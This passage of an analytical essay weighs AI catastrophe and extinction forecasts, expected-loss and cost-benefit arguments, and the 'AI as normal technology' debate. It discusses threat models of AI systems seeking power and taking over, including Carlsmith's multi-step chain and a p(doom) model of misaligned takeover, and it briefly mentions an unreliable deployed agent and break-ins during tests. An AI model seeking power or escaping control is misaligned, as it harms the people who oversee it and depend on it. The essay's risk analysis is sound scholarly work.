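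The LEAP panel now expects AGI much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast is an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the forecast is a 75 per cent chance that this happens by 2065, or about 60 per cent overall. Using 60 per cent in place of 22 would raise the superforecasters' extinction figure to about 0.6 per cent, still far below the 6 per cent that experts gave if AGI arrived by 2070. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what AGI would do rather than when it will arrive.

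Even the newer forecasts become outdated quickly. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecasts were that METR's longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability would be between three and four hours by the end of the year. METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### A question that merged two levels

Before these panels, the most widely quoted figures came from surveys of AI researchers. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

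Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one of the survey's questions, about the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. The question combines levels 3 and 4 of the ladder. One researcher might answer 5 per cent because humans and machines might go to war, another because people might slowly hand over every important decision, and a third by adding 4 per cent for disempowerment to 1 per cent for extinction. Their answers would be identical, so no later analysis could separate them. Newspapers that report the result as the chance of extinction overstate what the researchers said.

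Critics in *Scientific American* also object that the wording promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey in which researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words. Most concerns were more immediate and social, and extinction was not the main one. Both results can be right, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

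The survey's forecasts of progress also show how much wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Respondents also thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but by 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

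### From catastrophe to extinction

Because the tournament separated catastrophe from extinction, its figures show how likely forecasters thought one was to lead to the other. The AI experts gave 12 per cent for catastrophe by 2100 and 3 per cent for extinction. Nearly every extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = 3% / 12% = 25%

The same calculation for superforecasters gives 0.38 / 2.13, or about 18 per cent. The two groups disagree far more about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone. These are ratios of medians, so they describe the groups only roughly.

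The other 9 percentage points in the experts' forecast are for catastrophes with survivors, some of which would be at level 2 and some at level 3. They don't include a world where people peacefully and permanently lost control to AI, which needs a separate branch because it could happen without anyone dying.

Suppose, for illustration, that survivors fail to recover from one in ten of these catastrophes, and that quiet disempowerment has a 5 per cent chance of happening if no catastrophe occurs.

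| Branch | Chance by 2100 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, then extinction | 12% × 25% = 3% | 4 |
| Catastrophe, and survivors never recover | 9% × 10% = 0.9% | 3 |
| Catastrophe, and survivors recover | 9% × 90% = 8.1% | 2 |
| No catastrophe, but quiet disempowerment | 88% × 5% = 4.4% | 3 |
| Neither | 83.6% | 1, or no harm |

In this example, the total chance of some kind of permanent loss is 8.3 per cent. Counting only losses that follow a catastrophe would give 3.9 per cent, less than half the total. It might also make extinction seem the most likely permanent outcome, when level 3 is more likely at 5.3 per cent. The separate branches also matter for prevention, because vaccines and food stores would reduce the risk in the catastrophe branches but do nothing about quiet disempowerment.

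### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that can plan and understands its situation: 65 per cent.
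2. People have strong incentives to build and use it: 80 per cent.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power and cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion: 65 per cent.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power: 40 per cent.
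6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The probabilities of Carlsmith's first four steps multiply to about 14 per cent, and those of all six to about 5 per cent. Hadshar lists the 5 per cent beside forecasts of extinction, but Carlsmith's last steps are about power, not deaths, so the figure applies to levels 3 and above together.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four steps and allow for two routes. AI that can do all valuable work better than people has to arrive (p₁) and take over the main decisions (p₂). Its goals may then be misaligned from the start (p₃). If they are aligned at first, the AI may be unable to correct them later, when circumstances change or its actions turn out to have harmful side effects (p₄). The total is:

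p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50 per cent chance, the first route contributes 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25, for a total of about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner reach almost the same total by assuming that the technology is certain to arrive, with a 30 per cent chance of takeover, a 30 per cent chance of misalignment and a 50 per cent chance that an aligned AI cannot correct itself. Because their calculation leaves out the even chance that the technology does not arrive in the period, safety depends entirely on keeping control and getting the goals right.

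Growiec and Prettner chose numbers that match the public estimates of well-known people, and say that the steps are their own illustrations, so the close match is not evidence that the estimates are correct. Their "doom" includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and in their model a misaligned takeover always leads to one or the other. Greenblatt expects only about a quarter of misaligned takeovers to end in extinction. The model also sets the risk to zero without a takeover, which leaves out a pandemic that people start with AI's help. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that leaving out misuse and accidents makes the total too low.

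Writing the steps down makes disagreements easier to locate, but multiplying their probabilities can mislead in several ways. One is that small errors compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises the result from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2. Few people could be confident that their estimates are accurate to within ten points.

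A more serious error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose that catastrophe requires three failures, and that nobody knows whether AI is easy or hard to control. If control is easy, each failure has a 10 per cent chance, and if it is hard, 90 per cent. The two cases are equally likely, so each failure on its own has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying gives 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is 36.5 per cent. The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so the second then has an 82 per cent chance, and after both, the third has an 89 per cent chance. Carlsmith's method requires these conditional probabilities, but people who doubt the earlier steps find it difficult to imagine properly that those steps have happened.

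A chain with many steps also tends to produce a low probability simply because the steps are multiplied together. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give about 11 per cent. A single chain describes only one way for things to go wrong, so its result is a minimum for the total risk unless somebody adds the other ways.

### What the numbers can bear

The ladder's levels match the published forecasts only loosely.

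| Level | Nearest forecast | Why it doesn't fit exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained harm | 62% (experts) or 70% (superforecasters) for an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Includes far worse events |
| 2. Recoverable catastrophe | 9% (AI experts) or about 1.8% (superforecasters) by 2100: the tournament's catastrophes minus its extinctions | Leaves out disasters with fewer than about 800 million deaths, and includes some that people never recover from |
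| 3. Permanent loss without extinction | No separate figure | Surveys combine it with extinction |
| 4. Extinction | 3% (AI experts) or 0.38% (superforecasters) by 2100 | Allows up to 4,999 survivors |
| 5. Outcome worse than extinction | No separate figure | |

All of these numbers record what people believe. A weather forecaster's estimates can be tested by checking whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Estimates of extinction can't be tested this way because extinction can happen only once. Rewards for accuracy don't help much either, since a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival would not be alive to lose the reward.

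Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how people are asked to answer. In one test, which readers discuss under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test that. Estimates of 0.0001 and 0.01 per cent may therefore reflect little difference in what people think.

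The median forecast also depends on who takes part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. Nobody knows what the median would have been among experts who had no interest in joining.

The figures still support some conclusions. Every group in the tournament considered extinction much less likely than a catastrophe with survivors. The LEAP experts thought rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely. That ratio is probably more reliable than either of the estimates behind it, because the same people gave both.

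The forecasts support almost no conclusions about levels 3 and 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closest to covering them. The project brought together people worried about AI and sceptics in 2023. The two groups remained almost 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. That term covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a prosperous population under permanent AI rule would not have counted. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Very low well-being could include a future at level 5, but it could also mean a long period of misery from which people recover,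 and the answers do not show which the forecasters had in mind.

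## The case for giving the worst levels priority

Extinction could deserve more concern than a disaster with survivors even if it were much less likely, because it would do so much more harm. The argument for giving the worst levels priority has four premises.

1. The worst levels are far more severe than the others.
2. They are less likely, but not by enough to cancel out the difference in severity.
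3. People can do something to make them less likely.
4. Concern should go wherever a given amount of effort most reduces expected loss, which is severity multiplied by probability.

Together these imply that levels 3 to 5 deserve most of the effort, even if none of them is likely to happen.

Suppose that over some period an AI-assisted pandemic has a 5 per cent chance of killing 10 million people, and human extinction has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Suppose also that only the 8.2 billion people now alive count.

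| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5% | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Extinction | 1% | 8.2 billion | 82 million |

Extinction is a fifth as likely as the pandemic but has 164 times the expected loss. The two would be equal if the probability of extinction, p, were much lower:

p × 8,200,000,000 = 500,000, so p ≈ 0.006%

That is about one chance in 16,400, or 0.006 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts and the superforecasters both gave far higher chances of human extinction from AI by 2100, at 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was lower, at 0.0001 per cent.

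Bostrom points out, however, that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is seriously flawed, and that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent if it is. This alone adds 0.01 per cent to the risk, which is a hundred times their forecast and enough to put extinction back above the pandemic.

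A risk with a larger expected loss does not always deserve more effort, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. Suppose $1 billion could cut the chance of the pandemic from 5 to 4 per cent, but the chance of extinction only from 1 to 0.999 per cent. The money would save 100,000 lives on average if spent on preventing the pandemic, and 82,000 if spent on preventing extinction.

### Adding future generations

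The example leaves out everyone who might be born later. To show how much this matters, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, in a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes. Most people think the step from peace to 99 per cent killed is the larger one. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent killed was far larger, because the survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

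If only people alive today count, Parfit was wrong, because the war that kills 99 per cent kills about 8.1 billion people, and killing the survivors as well adds only 82 million deaths. Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which gives about 10^16 future lives of normal length. If those lives count too, killing the last 1 per cent loses over a million times as many lives as killing the other 99 per cent.

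On these assumptions, lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by even a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom therefore proposes the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats levels 3, 4 and 5 alike, and counts level 2 disasters only if they make a permanent loss more likely. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

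*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, argues that the maxipok rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with a biological weapon, and a strong world government would remove that risk. But the government would be somewhat authoritarian and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government gives 99 on average and accepting it gives 95, yet a follower of maxipok would accept it.

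Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough would gradually approach the best possible one. The essay replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. This seems right, and it also reveals a gap in the five levels, because a world that is slightly worse for ever fits none of them well. But the objection is a reason to care about permanent decisions of every size, and it does little to make extinction less important.

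### Who accepts this step

Bostrom's calculation depends on three assumptions: that lives are usually worth having, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, accept all three. People who think morality is about helping those who exist, not creating more people, reject the third. So do supporters of the Asymmetry, who give little or no moral weight to creating happy lives.

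Others think extinction is especially bad for reasons that don't involve counting future lives. It would end every culture and family, and leave the projects of earlier generations unfinished for ever. These reasons support Parfit's ranking, but they don't imply that the last 1 per cent of deaths would be a million times as bad as the rest.

The step also has consequences that few voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a government that acted on it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for very small reductions in risk, and might build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. No democracy could sustain such a policy for long, so they look for a case based on the interests of people now alive.

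### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use published estimates to put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 per cent per decade.

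1. A ten-year programme that includes vaccines, arms control and AI safety research would cost the United States less than $400 billion.
2. It would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
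4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the programme's benefit would exceed its cost even without counting people born later. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of these numbers. With the values they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

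The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

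That figure is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. To find how much they should actually spend, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best choice satisfies:

share spent on safety / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With Jones's rough, low values, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent of income. In the full model's baseline, the risk over the next decade is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then much higher than 1.8 per cent.

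| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Even in the baseline, a decade of this spending lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the exact number is unknown but "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

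In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With Jones's other baseline values, the best amount is zero when the risk for the decade is below roughly 0.3 per cent. The tournament's AI experts estimated a 3 per cent risk by 2100, which would be just above that threshold if spread evenly over the decades, while the superforecasters' estimate would be far below it.

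Sceptics may still have reason to spend something. The model assumes that the first $310 billion would remove only about 0.7 per cent of the removable risk, but early spending in a small field probably achieves more than that.

Counting only present people can also support taking more risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. On these figures, launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Few people would take that gamble with their own lives, and Bostrom's fuller models often favour waiting for safety to improve. The argument is mainly against long delays. It makes safety work more valuable, since each percentage point of risk removed would add 14 years to life expectancy.

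The case based on present people is narrower than the original argument. An event that kills 5 billion people could be at level 2, and extinction would kill fewer than twice as many. Some of the pandemic spending would pay for itself just by preventing another COVID-19. A peaceful and permanent loss of control, at level 3, barely counts because nobody dies. These calculations support concern about very large disasters, but they give little reason to rank permanent losses above the rest.

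### Why a dangerous world may have less to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous the world is, the less valuable it is to make it safer, though the opposite seems natural. If the danger is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so preventing one catastrophe gains less.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A civilisation that survives this century can expect a total of v/r, counting this century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the gain is:

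f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk adds the same expected value whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50, so the gain in each case is half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10^16 lives.

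The future regains its enormous value if the danger is temporary. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
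|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The case for priority requires the period of high risk to be short and the safety afterwards to be nearly complete. Thorstad doubts both, because new technology has so far raised the risk and there will be more of it. Greater wisdom or international unity might reduce the risk, but probably not by a factor of hundreds. For instance, uniting the largest countries would make each government care about at most 20 times as many people.

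Thorstad sets aside an important argument, that AI itself could end the perils. A well-aligned superintelligence might manage the other dangers, and the risk from creating it might come only once. This is speculative, but it doesn't have to be likely to matter. Even a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century raises the value of cutting today's risk by a tenth from 0.1 centuries to about 2.1. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the constant risk may be much lower than people assume. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive a billion years.

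Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust calculations that multiply a small change in risk by 10^16 lives, but it does not weaken the case based on people now alive.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If priority depends only on expected loss, a large enough loss can take priority however unlikely it is. Bostrom estimates that the future could hold at least 10^52 lives, if minds running on computers are included. An action with one chance in 10^30 of securing that future would be worth 10^22 lives on average, so it would take priority over an action certain to save everyone on Earth. Most people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point.

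*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1 per cent. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

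Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must do one of three things:

- accept that a tiny chance of a huge gain can be better than any certain good, which they call recklessness
- sometimes refuse an enormous increase in the gain because of a very slight fall in its probability, which they call timidity
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C

Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Setting a limit leads to timidity, which also has strange results. For example, the best action today could depend on how many happy people lived in a distant place that nobody can affect, because they might already have brought the total value close to the limit.

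In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that people can stop using the theory when it gives bad results. That is sensible, but it doesn't show where the theory stops working.

The case for concern about AI does not depend on such extreme numbers. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is about as likely as many dangers that people insure against. If only present people count, the loss cannot exceed 8.2 billion lives, so a chance of one in 10^30 is worth practically nothing. One person's work may have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, but one vote also has only a minute chance of deciding a national election. The problem is serious mainly for people who use astronomical numbers of future lives to justify projects that would almost certainly achieve nothing.

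### Does anyone know how to lower the risk?

The weakest premise is probably that action can make the worst levels less likely. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, since no experiment could measure a change of that size in the chance of an event that has never happened. They ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what people know, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Jones's values for effectiveness are also assumptions, and his results depend heavily on them.

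Safety work might even do harm. Thorstad gives the example of technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth, which could also push them towards it. Some people who worry about existential risk oppose developing it for that reason. Alignment research could similarly do harm by giving a cruel ruler an obedient AI.

Competition is another obstacle. Gilson reports that Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each reasons that slowing down alone would achieve little. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, or controlling advanced AI through international agreements, as with nuclear weapons, but admits that AI may be harder to contain.

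The best reply is that the work needs only a very small effect to be worth funding. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's programme. On their cautious assumptions, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Developers have already made some models behave better in tests, though nobody knows whether this would carry over to a superintelligence. It seems reasonable to expect careful work to help a little on average, but this supports spending on the most credible projects, not on every project said to reduce existential risk.

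Growiec and Prettner point to another option, not building the technology. In their model, a planner acting for humanity may prefer to do without AI that can replace all human labour if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated. The result reverses only if the benefits of ever-greater wealth have no upper limit.

### Why some people put level 5 first

The same argument can extend to outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth +1, extinction 0 and a future dominated by suffering −1. Compared with the good future, extinction is a loss of 1 and the future of suffering a loss of 2. But if extinction has a 1 per cent chance and the future of suffering a 0.01 per cent chance, the expected loss from extinction is 50 times that from the future of suffering.

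Now suppose that suffering counts 99 times as much as happiness of the same size. The bad future is then worth −99 and the loss is 100, so its expected loss equals that of extinction. Anyone who gives suffering more weight than that should put level 5 first. For someone who gives no weight to creating happy lives, extinction is a loss only to the people alive at the time, and a vast future of suffering could outweigh that loss even at a very low probability. Shulman and Thornley note that some people who care most about the long-term future put preventing suffering ahead of making sure that future generations exist.

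This ranking makes the problem of tiny probabilities harder to avoid. A limit on how good things can get is at least plausible, since a long and happy life might eventually have little left to gain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because another year of misery seems no less bad after many others. Someone who sets an upper limit to avoid being reckless about happiness could therefore still be reckless about suffering, and give up any certain good for a tiny reduction in the chance of level 5.

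## The case for the less severe levels and for choosing under uncertainty

There are three arguments for more concern with contained harm (level 1) and recoverable catastrophe (level 2). The first is that there is better evidence for these harms. The second is that it is easier to check whether efforts to reduce them are working. A bank can count how much money fraudsters steal from its customers, but nobody can check whether a programme has lowered the chance of extinction. The third is that these harms can weaken the institutions that prevent worse ones.

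### Better evidence, measurable progress and weaker institutions

Privacy violations, discrimination and deepfake fraud already harm people every day, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), because they think research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Further observation would do much less to settle the chance of a nuclear war.

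The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify spending less effort on speculative risks. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 because it could have hit Earth. The argument from evidence also favours level 1 much more than level 2, since AI has not yet caused a recoverable catastrophe. The records are patchy even at level 1. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

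The argument from measurement is stronger. Suppose fraudsters use AI to cheat 1,000 of a bank's customers each month, and a new filter stops a tenth of these frauds. Chance would typically move the monthly count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a fall of 100 would be noticeable almost at once. Now suppose a programme halves the chance of extinction over a decade, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, so survival would be almost no evidence that the programme had worked.

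Measurements can still mislead. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet recognized it. People who work only on what they can measure may also neglect larger problems, such as a slow loss of influence over governments.

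The argument about institutions is related to accumulative risk, in which small disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down. Barak lists harms that could weaken society in this way without being catastrophic themselves, including safety incidents that cause fear, growing inequality, and disinformation that reduces trust. Policy could also swing between rapid deployment and backlash. Barak suggests that in the worst case, people would block AI in health care and self-driving cars while armies hurried to deploy autonomous weapons.

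Small harms can also strengthen institutions. After automated trading contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. And if contained harms matter because they lead to worse ones, people should prioritize those most likely to do so. They would work on election interference before faulty customer-service chatbots, even if the chatbots annoyed far more people. The argument about institutions is therefore mostly a reason to care about the higher levels, and only the other two arguments are reasons to care about levels 1 and 2 for their own sake.

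### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Electricity did little for productivity for about 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

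Narayanan and Kapoor make a largely separate argument about safety. A model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because someone who asks for a persuasive email may want it to sell shoes or to steal passwords. They therefore want the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, and they expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. They also argue that a system that misreads instructions would never get important work, because it would fail at less important work first.

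Events in 2026 support the first claim and undermine the second. Companies gave agents access to live databases before anyone had shown that the agents were reliable, and PocketOS found that an agent it used was unreliable. But in several of the break-ins during tests, defences outside the model limited the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's overall strategy is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because the techniques are widely known and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave many organisations dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

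Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in almost any future. The exceptions include open models and competition between developers, which they favour but acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

The most direct reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing models so capable that today's arguments about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual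 start does not make AI similar to earlier technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger, because AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also accept that limits on access might help in the short run, but they put resilience first because they think similar abilities would become widely available within a few months anyway.

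They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. This is a serious weakness of resilience as a policy. Restrictions and resilience should both be judged by what governments would actually enforce and fund, and by that standard resilience looks less attractive than it does on paper.

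Narayanan and Kapoor have also revised their view of self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they said their thesis would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the thesis "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

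That test is hard to pass. METR estimates that AI has already helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that AI can speed up research a lot before it can write a good paper alone. The revision also weakens the case for putting the lower levels first. The original argument was meant to hold however likely self-improvement is, but if self-improvement could overturn the framework, the case depends on that likelihood.

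### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is harming now. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. Sinha complains that safety fears took over the discussion of AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. But the break-in fits this complaint poorly, because it was a present harm.

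The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. All then rated their concern about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

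This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't settle whether concern about extinction takes time and money away from other problems, because legislators' hours and research budgets are limited in a way that worry is not. State legislation in 2024 offers a rough check. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American states considered 700 AI-related bills that year and passed dozens. California was fighting over an AI safety bill aimed at catastrophes the same year, so the fight did not stop other legislation, though nobody knows how much more would have passed without it.

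According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that fight also did harm by helping to turn sceptics of catastrophic risk into an organised camp. Hostility between the two camps may make it hard to pass even the laws that both want.

### Remedies that conflict

A measure that reduces the risk at one level can increase it at another. Barak describes the main conflict as between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies would make it harder for a terrorist to get help with a pathogen, but it would also give a few people abilities that nobody else could match. Spreading those abilities widely would have the opposite effects. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to go well, and would keep restrictions narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks.

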